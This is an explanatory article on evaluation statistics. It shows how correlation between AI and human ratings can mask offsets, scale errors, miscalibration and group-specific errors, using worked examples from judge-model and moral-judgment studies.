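# How correlation scores can hide large errors on specific cases in AI safety and value evaluations

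## What correlation, absolute error, calibration and worst-group error measure

Developers and researchers often test an AI system's judgment by comparing its scores with human scores for the same cases. The scores may rate how harmful a request is, how wrong an act is, or how good another system's answer is. Evaluators then reduce the comparison to a single number, very often a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. The scores can differ greatly even when the correlation is near 1, though readers tend to take such a correlation to mean that they are nearly equal.

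Suppose people rate the harm in five cases on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model rates the same five:

| Case | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Model score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation is exactly 1, the highest possible, but the model's scores are 3 points below the human ratings on average and 5 points below on the most harmful case. If a platform sets a cut-off of 7 and treats every case scoring above it as harmful, cases D and E count as harmful under the human ratings, but no case does under the model's scores.

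### Reference ratings and judge models

The human row of the table holds the reference ratings, which are the human scores that evaluators compare with a model's scores. Each reference rating is usually an average over several raters, which makes it steadier than one person's opinion but hides disagreement. Three raters who give 6, 6 and 6 produce the same reference as three who give 2, 6 and 10, so a model that answers 6 could agree with all three raters or with only one.

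In the model row, evaluators sometimes care about the model's own judgment, for example whether it finds the same acts wrong as people do. Other times they use the model as a judge, meaning a large language model (LLM) that scores other models' outputs in place of human raters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this practice for chatbots under the name "LLM-as-a-judge". According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the usual checks on a judge are correlation with human quality ratings, rank correlation between the systems under test, and rates of agreement with people's labels or with their choices between two answers. Using correlation this way predates judge models. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), which covers software that generates text, already described correlation with human judgments as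 the most widely used test of an automatic metric.

### Pearson's correlation

The ordinary correlation is Pearson's r. Write $x_i$ for the model's score on case $i$, $y_i$ for the reference rating, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the two averages. Let $u_i = x_i - \bar{x}$ and $v_i = y_i - \bar{y}$ be the distances from those averages. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum u_i^2 \cdot \sum v_i^2}}$$

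For each case, the top line multiplies the model's score minus the model's average by the human rating minus the human average. The product is positive when the score and the rating are both above or both below their averages. Dividing by the spread of the two lists keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the example the averages are 3 and 6, so the differences are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for the model and −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 for the people. The products add up to 20. The squared differences add up to 10 for the model and 40 for the people, so r is 20 divided by the square root of 10 × 40, which is 1.

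Nowhere does the formula subtract a human rating from a model score, and so r stays the same when someone shifts or stretches the scores. Replace every $x_i$ with $a + bx_i$, where $b$ is positive. The model's average becomes $a + b\bar{x}$, so $a$ cancels out of every distance and each distance grows by the factor $b$. The top line grows by $b$, the bottom line grows by $\sqrt{b^2} = b$, and the ratio does not move. (A negative $b$ would flip the sign.)

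A model's scores have an offset if they differ from the reference scores by a constant amount, and a scale error if they are spread too narrowly or too widely. The opening example has a scale error because each model score is half the human rating. Adding 3 points to each model score gives 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and reduces the average gap from 3 points to 1.2, while doubling the original scores eliminates the gap. The original scores and both adjusted sets all have a correlation of 1 with the human ratings.

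The correlation r measures how well the best-fitting straight line recovers the human ratings from the model's scores. Its square is the share of the variance in the human ratings that this line accounts for. But the evaluator fits the line afterwards, using the human ratings. In the example, the line is "human rating = 2 × model score", and a platform that deploys the model gets its scores without that doubling.

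Verbal labels for r don't help with this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of judge models, labels any correlation of 0.80 or more "very strong", which would include the five-case model's. But it uses r only as the first of two steps. The second is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two raters choose the same category than they would by chance.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations ask only how far the model puts the cases in the same order as people do. For Spearman's, one replaces each score with its rank and computes r on the ranks. When no two scores tie, this comes to

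$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a case's two ranks and $n$ the number of cases. Kendall's correlation goes through all pairs of cases and counts those that model and people order the same way ($C$) and those that they order oppositely ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Ties are common when people rate on a five-point scale, and both measures then need an adjusted version.

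Spearman's and Kendall's correlations both equal 1 in the opening example. If the model swapped cases C and D and scored the five cases 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, Spearman's correlation would fall to 0.9 and Kendall's to 0.8, since one of the ten pairs would be in the wrong order. The same mistake lowers the two measures by different amounts, so a Spearman correlation from one evaluation is not comparable with a Kendall correlation from another.

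Both rank correlations stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores. Model scores of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.9 would still give a perfect 1. Rank correlation therefore misses every error that Pearson's r misses, as well as errors that stretch the scale unevenly without changing the order. This sometimes makes it the fairer measure. Suppose the model's developer corrects only the score for case E, from 5 to 10. The average gap falls from 3 points to 2, and the most harmful case now clears the cut-off. The rank correlations stay at 1, but Pearson's r drops to 0.89 because the five points no longer lie on a straight line.

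Rank correlation doesn't take into account how far apart two ratings are. If a model reverses a pair that people rated 6.0 and 6.1, Kendall's tau falls by as much as if it had reversed a pair rated 2 and 10. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* raises this problem for text-generation systems. Many of these systems differ very little in score, so a metric that orders near-equal systems differently than people do gets a much lower rank correlation.

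### Mean absolute error and root mean squared error

The mean absolute error does subtract one score from the other. It is the average size of the gap, in the units of the scale:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |x_i - y_i|$$

It answers the question that many readers think a correlation answers: how far off is the model, typically? The root mean squared error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

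$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

For the five cases, the mean absolute error is 3 and the root mean squared error is about 3.3. Squaring gives large errors more weight. A model that misses every one of five cases by 1 point and a model that gets four exactly right and misses the fifth by 5 points both have a mean absolute error of 1, but their root mean squared errors are 1 and about 2.2. EUMeTrain's teaching page on forecasts, *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, explains that the root mean squared error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error, and that the two are equal only when all the errors have the same size. Reporting both therefore gives a rough idea of how unevenly the errors fall. Neither measure is better in general. Hodson (2022), *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, shows that root mean squared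 error is the right choice when errors follow a bell curve, and mean absolute error when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

Both measures ignore whether scores are too high or too low. A model that scores everything 3 points too low gets the same error as one that scores everything 3 points too high. The average *signed* gap distinguishes the two. Evaluators can also split the squared error into parts due to offset, scale and scatter.

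A low error does not guarantee a high correlation either. Suppose people rate five cases 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4, and a model scores them 5.3, 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.1. The mean absolute error is 0.16 points, which is small on a ten-point scale, but the correlation (r) is exactly 0. Medical researchers know this problem well, and *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* credits the statisticians Bland and Altman with the point that either association or agreement can be high while the other is low.

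### Calibration

Many safety tools put out a probability, for example a 70% chance that a message is harmful. Calibration is the property that such scores mean what they say. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. If $f(X)$ is the score for a case $X$, and $Y$ is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, a perfectly calibrated score satisfies

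$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p \quad \text{for every score } p \text{ that occurs}$$

On a rating scale, calibration means that cases a model scores 5 should have an average human rating of 5. In the opening example, the case with a score of 5 has a human rating of 10. Because real scores rarely repeat exactly, evaluators usually group nearby scores into bins to check calibration.

A model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about medical risk models, which can give sick patients higher risks than healthy ones and still overstate everyone's risk. If a safety classifier gives every harmful prompt a score of 0.2 and every harmless prompt a score of 0.1, the correlation between its scores and the true labels is 1. But all of the prompts that score 0.2 are harmful, and if the classifier were calibrated, only one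 in five would be.

Calibration doesn't measure whether a classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If 30 of 100 prompts are harmful, a classifier that gives every prompt a score of 0.3 is still perfectly calibrated. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a constant score like this to show that calibration does not imply accuracy. Pearson's r is undefined here because the classifier's scores don't vary, so its formula divides by zero.

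"Well calibrated" can also mean several things. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four grades:

- mean calibration, where the average predicted risk matches the overall rate of events;
- weak calibration, where the predictions are also neither too extreme nor too timid on the whole;
- moderate calibration, where the match holds at each level of predicted risk;
- strong calibration, where it holds for every combination of the model's inputs, a goal they call utopian.

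The lowest grade of calibration is easy to pass because it requires only that the average score match the overall rate of harmful prompts. If a classifier scores half of the prompts 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and 50% of each half are harmful, its average is right but its scores are off by 40 percentage points in both halves.

### Worst-group error

A figure averaged over all cases lets the common kinds of case outweigh the rare ones. Worst-group error is the error in whichever group of cases has the largest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as a maximum over groups $g$ of the average loss, where the loss $\ell$ can be any measure of error, such as the absolute gap:

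$$\max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of cases in the group. They are concerned with models that are accurate on average but fail consistently on unusual groups. Suppose an evaluation has 90 requests in English, with a mean absolute error of 0.5 points, and 10 in Swahili, with a mean absolute error of 5. The overall mean absolute error is 0.95, and the worst-group error is 5. Averaging the two languages with equal weight would give 2.75. Which of the three to report depends on the claim, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for evaluations across groups of people. The overall error of 0.95 can support a claim about the typical request in this set, but not a claim that the model works for Swahili speakers.

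Worst-group error depends on how the cases are grouped. An average over ten cases is unreliable, and taking the maximum over many small groups tends to pick out one whose error is high by chance, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* also asks for group sizes and uncertainty to be reported with the scores. If the evaluators had grouped the requests by topic, the Swahili errors might have been spread across all the groups and gone unnoticed. A tail failure, meaning a large error on a rare or extreme case, can also go unnoticed in a large group where most errors are small.

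### Why evaluators use correlation

Researchers often choose r because it does not depend on units. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, a personality psychology paper, justifies using r on the grounds that it is simple and independent of measurement units, and accepts that r treats two profiles as identical if a straight line relates them. AI evaluators also have to compare scores in different units. People may give one to five stars, while a judge model gives marks out of 100 and a classifier gives a probability. A mean absolute error between stars and probabilities is meaningless until someone decides how to convert one into the other, but a correlation needs no conversion. Correlation also lets evaluators compare results from tests with different scales, although r depends on which cases each test contains.

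Many tasks need only the order of the scores. A judge model used to pick the better of two answers makes the same choice if it halves every score. A moderator who has time to read only two of the five cases in the opening example, and starts at the top of the model's list, reads E and D, the two that people rated most harmful. Halving matters when someone compares a score with a fixed number or reads it as an amount of harm, so the same model is useless as an automatic filter with a cut-off of 7.

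| Measure | Question it answers | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson, Spearman, Kendall) | Do the scores rise and fall with the human ratings? | Cases in the wrong order; with Pearson's r, also a bent scale | Offsets, scale errors, scores on the wrong side of a cut-off |
| Mean absolute error | How many points off is the average score? | Offsets, scale errors and scatter | The direction of the error; whether a few cases account for most of it |
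| Calibration | Do the scores mean what they say? | Probabilities that are too high, too low, too extreme or too timid | Scores that cannot tell one case from another |
| Worst-group error | How large is the error in the group that fares worst? | Failures that fall mainly on one group | Failures in groups that nobody defined; single large errors within a group |

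## How an offset or a wrong scale escapes correlation

The model in the five-case example has a correlation of 1 with the human ratings but a mean squared error of 11 (a root mean squared error of about 3.3). A little algebra shows where this error comes from and why none of it lowers r.

### Splitting the squared error into offset, scale and scatter

Take $u_i$ and $v_i$ again as the distances of the model's score and the human rating from their own averages. The gap on a case is the gap between the two averages plus the gap between the two distances:

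$$x_i - y_i = (\bar{x} - \bar{y}) + (u_i - v_i)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the cases gives the mean squared error. The cross term vanishes because distances from an average add up to zero, which leaves $(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2$ plus the average of $(u_i - v_i)^2$. Let $s_x$ and $s_y$ be the standard deviations, so that $s_x^2$ is the average of $u_i^2$ and $s_y^2$ the average of $v_i^2$. By the definition of r, the average of $u_i v_i$ is $r s_x s_y$. The average of $(u_i - v_i)^2$ is therefore $s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2 r s_x s_y$, and regrouping gives

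$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2 + (s_x - s_y)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1 - r)$$

The first term is the offset and the second is the scale error. The third is scatter, the only term that contains r, and it is zero when the points lie on a rising straight line.

In the example the averages are 3 and 6, so the offset term is 9. The standard deviations are $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{8}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the scale term is 2. The scatter term is 0 because r is 1. The table compares this model with three altered versions of it, always against human ratings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10:

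| Model scores | Offset term | Scale term | Scatter term | Mean squared error | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 (3 added) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 (doubled) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 8, 6, 10 (doubled, C and D swapped) | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

An evaluator who ranked the models by r would place the last below the first, even though the last model's mean squared error is about a seventh of the first's.

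The same arithmetic applies when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose the model's scores and the human ratings both have a standard deviation of 2 points, and r is 0.9. The scatter term of the mean squared error is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. A one-point offset adds 1.0, which is more than the entire scatter term. Raising r to 0.95 would reduce the error by only 0.4.

A narrow spread of scores isn't always a fault. Suppose r is only 0.6 and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2. A model that matches this spread has a mean squared error of 3.2 even with no offset. If its scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead, the scale term rises from 0 to 0.64, but the scatter term falls from 3.2 to 1.92, so the total drops to 2.56, the lowest that r allows. A rater who is often unsure makes smaller errors overall by staying near the average. The best spread is $r s_y$, so a compressed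 range is a problem only when it is narrower than the model's uncertainty justifies.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a coefficient that keeps the familiar range of −1 to 1 but measures closeness to one particular line, the 45-degree line on which score and rating are equal. In the notation used here, the formula in Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* is

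$$\rho_c = \frac{2 r s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

The denominator is the average mean squared error after randomly shuffling the model's scores among the cases. Lin's coefficient is therefore 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and 0 when the model's actual error equals that average. In the five-case example, the numerator is 8 and the denominator is 2 + 8 + 9 = 19, so the coefficient is 8/19, or about 0.42. Adding 3 points to each of the model's scores raises it to 0.8, and doubling the model's original scores instead raises it to 1.

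The coefficient also equals r multiplied by a penalty. The manual for Genstat, the statistics program of the software company VSNi, writes the penalty as

$$C_b = \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_x}{s_y}, \qquad u = \frac{\bar{x} - \bar{y}}{\sqrt{s_x s_y}}$$

The penalty is 1 when the averages and spreads match and smaller otherwise, so Lin's coefficient can never be further from zero than r. In the example, $v$ is 0.5 and $u$ is −1.5, which gives a penalty of 0.42. Because r is 1, the coefficient is also 0.42. A model with no offset, the right spread and an r of 0.42 would get the same coefficient. A developer could repair only the first model with simple arithmetic, so evaluators learn more when they also see r or the three error terms.

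### Intraclass correlation for consistency and for agreement

Studies with several raters more often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between cases. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six versions. The choice that matters most here is whether differences between the raters' averages should count as error. If $k$ raters score the same $n$ cases, the two versions for a single rater are

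$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{B - E}{B + (k-1)E}$$

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{B - E}{B + (k-1)E + k(J - E)/n}$$

$B$ measures how much the cases differ from one another, $J$ how much the raters' averages differ, and $E$ the disagreement left over. All three are mean squares from an analysis of variance, a standard way of dividing up variation. The agreement version has an extra term for $J$, so a rater who is stricter or more lenient than the others lowers it.

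For the five cases, with the model and the human average as the two raters, $B$ is 11.25, $J$ is 22.5 and $E$ is 1.25. Consistency is 0.80 and agreement is 10/21, or about 0.48. The consistency version ignores the offset but not the scale error, so it is below 1 even though r is 1. With two raters, it equals Lin's coefficient without the offset term, which is 8/10 here. The agreement version closely resembles Lin's full coefficient, which is 0.42 here. The difference comes from small-sample corrections that shrink as the number of cases grows.

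The choice of ICC version can change how reliable a set of ratings appears. Shrout and Fleiss worked through a table of six cases rated by four judges whose average ratings differed widely. For a single judge, consistency was 0.71 and agreement was 0.29. For the average of all four judges, the figures were 0.91 and 0.62. Shrout and Fleiss complained that researchers often failed to report which version they had used, and without that information a reader can't interpret an ICC of 0.7.

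Bartko argued in 1976 that the consistency version of the intraclass correlation is never a fair measure of raters. Shrout and Fleiss replied that it suits a study in which one judge rates everything and the researcher only wants to correlate those ratings with something else, since the judge's strictness then doesn't affect the result. The same holds for a judge model that only ranks answers. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions. If the two are nearly equal, there is no sign of a systematic offset. If consistency is clearly higher, there is an offset, and both figures should be reported.

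### Limits of agreement

Medical researchers faced this problem when deciding whether a new instrument could replace an old one. In *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared a large and a small meter that both measure how fast a person can breathe out. They tested 17 people and found a correlation of 0.94. They argued that this was weak evidence of agreement, because two instruments built to measure the same quantity are almost certain to correlate, especially when the people tested vary widely. They also cited an older comparison in which two such meters had a correlation of 0.992. When the experimenters connected the meters so that both measured the same breath, the correlation rose to 0.996, which they called a "material improvement". Bland and Altman wrote that if a correlation of 0.992 can be materially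 improved, researchers need to rethink what counts as a high correlation.

Their alternative starts from the differences. For each case, subtract one measurement from the other, then take the average difference $\bar{d}$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the differences. The limits of agreement are

$$\bar{d} - 2s \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{d} + 2s$$

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between these limits. The two meters differed by only 2.1 litres per minute on average, but $s$ was 38.8, so the limits were −80 and +76 litres per minute. Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for clinical use. For two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood, the limits were −2.0 and +2.8 percentage points, and they accepted the new method. Someone who knows how people will use the measurements has to judge how large a difference would be harmless, ideally before anyone collects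 the data.

In the five-case example, the average difference is −3 points and $s$ is 1.58, so the limits are about −6.2 and 0.2. But the gaps grow steadily from 1 point to 5, and a single pair of limits doesn't show this. Bland and Altman therefore recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements, where such a trend is easy to see. When the gaps grow in proportion to the values, they take logarithms first, which turns differences into ratios. The ratio is one half in all five cases, so it describes the model's error exactly.

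If an old measurement method gives varying results for the same person, even a perfect new method won't agree with it. Human ratings that change from one day to the next limit a model's agreement with them in the same way.

### Agreement between model judges and people

In *Judging the Judges*, an early study of judge models, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) showed that a judge can rank systems well and still give them the wrong scores. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judge models marked each answer right or wrong. A model's score was the percentage of its answers marked right. They chose trivia because people rarely disagree about which answers are right. To measure agreement between judges and humans, they used Scott's pi, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The best judges of the time, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, reached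 0.87 or 0.88, against 0.96 for individual people compared with the majority human verdict. Even so, these judges' scores could differ from the human-assigned scores by up to 5 points.

The size of such a gap depends on the direction of the judge's mistakes. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of answers and passes a wrong answer every time it disagrees, it raises the score by 5 points. If its mistakes are split equally between passing wrong answers and failing right ones, the score is correct. Thakur and colleagues found that most judges tended to err towards "correct". A judge that is equally lenient towards every system doesn't change the ranking. A simple program that passed any answer containing one of the reference answers had a pi of only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

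A judge can also be more lenient toward some groups than others. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used GPT-5 to grade work that people had produced with help from GPT or Claude models. They validated this judge by rank correlation, which averaged 0.301 with the human raters' consensus, about the same as the 0.298 between pairs of raters. On the five-point scale, the judge's average was above the human average by 0.33 points for GPT-assisted work and 0.15 points for Claude-assisted work. People rated the GPT-assisted work 0.12 points higher than the Claude-assisted work, while the judge rated it 0.29 points higher. With only 54 submissions per task, the exact difference in leniency is uncertain, but the rank correlation could not have revealed it at any sample size.

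Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 65 studies of essay grading in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. They took quadratic weighted kappas from 38 studies, ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, and Pearson or Spearman correlations from 22 others, ranging from 0.05 to 0.91. The remaining five used other measures. The correlations were slightly higher, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between two sets of marks to the average expected if the marks were paired by chance. For numerical marks, it is equivalent to Lin's coefficient.

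Li, Chen and colleagues say the correlations are higher because correlation measures association rather than exact agreement and because it lacks kappa's correction for chance. The first explanation is better, since scores unrelated to the human marks also have an expected r of zero. For a single set of marks, only offset and scale error separate Pearson's r from this kappa, and kappa can never exceed r when r is positive. The synthesis can't show how large the difference usually is, because the reviewers calculated no pooled averages and recorded only kappa when a study reported both, so the two groups contain different studies. But a correlation of 0.7 in one essay study and a kappa of 0.7 in another are not equally good results, since any offset or scale error has already lowered the kappa.

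The most direct comparison of agreement and error is in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026). Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Everyone rated every item three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The paper compares the average human score with the average model score on each item, using the agreement version of the ICC and a normalised error, which is the mean absolute error divided by the length of the scale.

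| Scale | ICC between people and models | Normalised error | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 1.2 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 11.5 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, though not on every benchmark. The choice of scale affected a model's scores even after the researchers converted them to a common range. For the chatbot answers in MT-Bench, the ICC between a model's scores on the three scales averaged only 0.74, when the scores should have matched almost perfectly.

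These figures are also for a panel of six models, and averaging removes some of each model's error. On the 0–5 scale, single models ranged from an ICC of 0.816 for GPT-4o to 0.596 for the much smaller Mistral 7B, and all six had a larger normalised error than the panel. The single-model figures are the relevant ones for a developer who uses one judge model.

### What agreement coefficients miss

Pooling the six benchmarks hides large differences between them. The table shows the results on the 0–5 scale. Panel reliability is the ICC among the six models.

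| Benchmark | What raters scored | Reliability of model panel | ICC between people and models | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.969 | 0.905 | 0.102 |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | 0.957 | 0.891 | 0.095 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.963 | 0.862 | 0.130 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.100 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.820 | 0.565 | 0.157 |
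| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 0.632 | 0.517 | 0.085 |
| All six pooled | | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.111 |

The models seem nearly interchangeable from their pooled reliability of 0.944, but on summaries their reliability is only 0.573. Li, Zhao and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". The human panel's reliability was at least 0.88 on every benchmark, so the tasks were not too vague to rate consistently. Pooling also raises the ICC between people and models, which is 0.853 when pooled but averages 0.72 over the six benchmarks. By contrast, the pooled error is just the average of the six errors.

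MT-Bench has both the lowest agreement and the smallest error in the table. This can happen because an ICC depends on how large the errors are relative to the spread of the true scores. Suppose a rater's errors have a variance of 1. If the true scores have a variance of 9, the ICC is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the true scores have a variance of 1, the ICC falls to 0.5, although the rater is just as accurate. Lin's coefficient and quadratic weighted kappa depend on the spread in the same way. A low ICC on closely bunched answers means the judge can't reliably tell them apart, which matters to someone who wants to pick the best answer. Someone who needs each score to be within half a point of the human one should look at the error in points or the limits of agreement.

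Like r, these measures average over cases. Suppose a model rates 100 cases, ten at each whole-number human rating from 1 to 10. It matches 99 of them exactly but gives one of the most harmful cases a 1 instead of a 10. Lin's coefficient is 0.95 and the mean absolute error is 0.09 points. The limits of agreement are about −1.9 and 1.7, much smaller than the 9-point error, because the differences are far from normally distributed. Bland and Altman's plot would show the case as a single point far below all the others.

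## Moral judgment ratings: near-perfect correlation with errors on single cases

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues tested whether a language model could stand in for human participants in studies of moral judgment. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios, which ranged from yelling at a server or stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human averages from five earlier psychology papers.

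The researchers showed the model 16 other scenarios as examples before the test and checked that it had not memorised the test scenarios. In one of the five datasets, they could separate raters by gender and age, and r stayed above 0.93 in every group. Earlier language models had reached about 0.79 on a coarser task, predicting whether people call an act immoral at all.

They answered the question in the title cautiously, calling the result "just one anecdote" and writing that models would probably never fully replace participants, though they could help researchers try out ideas, pilot questions and check findings afterwards. Moral ratings might also be unusually easy to predict, because they depend so much on features that a text makes obvious, such as an intention to harm or a vulnerable victim. They also listed cases that GPT-3.5 got wrong. People condemned coaches who rooted for the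 opposing team, but the model's ratings did not. Its ratings of killing enemies in war were also harsher than people's.

The correlation is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could tell the acts people admire from the acts they condemn. But the article doesn't report how many points the model's ratings were off by, which a researcher needs to know to use them in place of human ratings.

### Gaps on 52 of 60 scenarios

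Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher whose earlier scenarios were among the 464, and his colleagues later tested the same GPT-3.5 model and the newer GPT-4o in a study published in *Scientific Reports*. They compared the models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with those of 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly and meaningfully from human judgment in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

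For good and bad acts, this exaggerates the range of the ratings, a scale error that does not affect r. Overrating neutral acts instead makes the relationship between the two sets of scores less linear, which lowers r, but only a little when most of the spread comes from the two ends of the scale.

Grizzard and colleagues also found that the models' scores clumped. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging explains some of this contrast, because the mean of many ratings can fall almost anywhere on the scale, whereas one person answering in whole numbers on a nine-point scale could give at most nine different scores. Still, a researcher who replaces the human average with a model's score gets identical numbers for situations that people see as very different.

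Clumping lowers correlation surprisingly little. Suppose people rate ten cases from 1 to 10, one case at each rating, and a model gives one score to the cases rated 1 and 2, a higher score to those rated 3 and 4, and so on. If the model's five scores are evenly spaced, r is still 0.98.

How much the count of 52 matters depends on how large a gap has to be to count. Human averages are themselves uncertain. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study with 727 participants, repeatedly split its human raters into two halves and compared their averages. On a scale from −4 to +4, the halves differed by 0.23 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in all 1,000 splits. A test that only checks whether the absolute gaps are larger than zero would therefore find "misalignment" between two groups of people.

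### The size of the errors behind r = 0.99

A third study can be used to calculate the errors in rating-scale points. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of the 464 scenarios, put them into a common format and collected new ratings from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They also wrote an altered version of each scenario with a different meaning. Each of the 374 people in the final sample rated either the originals or the altered versions.

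GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur each rated both sets ten times. Centaur is a version of Llama that researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. For the original scenarios, the correlation with the human averages was 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 0.99 for the other three models.

Schröder and colleagues list the average human and GPT-4o-mini ratings for every scenario. They don't report the model's error in points, so the errors below are this report's calculations from their table. On the original wording, GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error is 0.89 points, nearly four times the 0.23-point difference between two halves of a human sample in the later study. Its largest error is 1.64 points.

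| Scenario (shortened) | People | GPT-4o-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information | −2.30 | −3.94 | −1.64 |
| Whipping a pony that had escaped from its pen | −1.96 | −3.58 | −1.62 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam | −2.24 | −3.80 | −1.56 |
| Executing enemy troops who are surrendering | −2.49 | −4.00 | −1.51 |
| Leaving children in a hot car for two hours | −3.35 | −3.90 | −0.55 |
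| Turning down a well-paid job at a weapons company on principle | 2.40 | 3.86 | +1.46 |
| Campaigning to free wrongly convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 | +1.26 |
| Helping a colleague start a car and missing part of a concert | 2.90 | 2.96 | +0.06 |

People rated cheating in the exam 1.11 points less harshly than leaving the children in the car, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two differed by only 0.10 points.

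The mean squared error over the 30 scenarios is 1.00, of which offset accounts for 0.02, scale for 0.78 and scatter for 0.20. GPT-4o-mini's scores are more spread out than the human averages, with a standard deviation of 3.77 points compared with 2.89. The model rated all 14 unethical acts lower than people did, by 1.11 points on average, and 15 of the 16 ethical acts higher. These errors nearly cancel, leaving an average signed gap of only −0.15 points, so an evaluator who checked only for a general tendency to be too harsh or too lenient would find almost none.

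The model's ratings are more extreme than the human averages partly because people disagree. An average can reach −4 only if every rater chooses −4. The model's ten answers to a scenario were usually almost identical, so it behaves like one person with firm views, whose ratings would also look extreme next to an average. The error is still just as large for anyone who wants to predict the average.

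GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of giving a coat to someone in the cold average 3.04, close to the human average of 3.09, but their standard deviation is 2.47, compared with at most 0.26 for each of the other 29 scenarios. Nine ratings near 3.8 and one near −4 would produce these figures, so the model almost certainly rated a kind act as extremely unethical once in ten tries. Averaging the ratings hid this error and brought the model's score closer to the human one.

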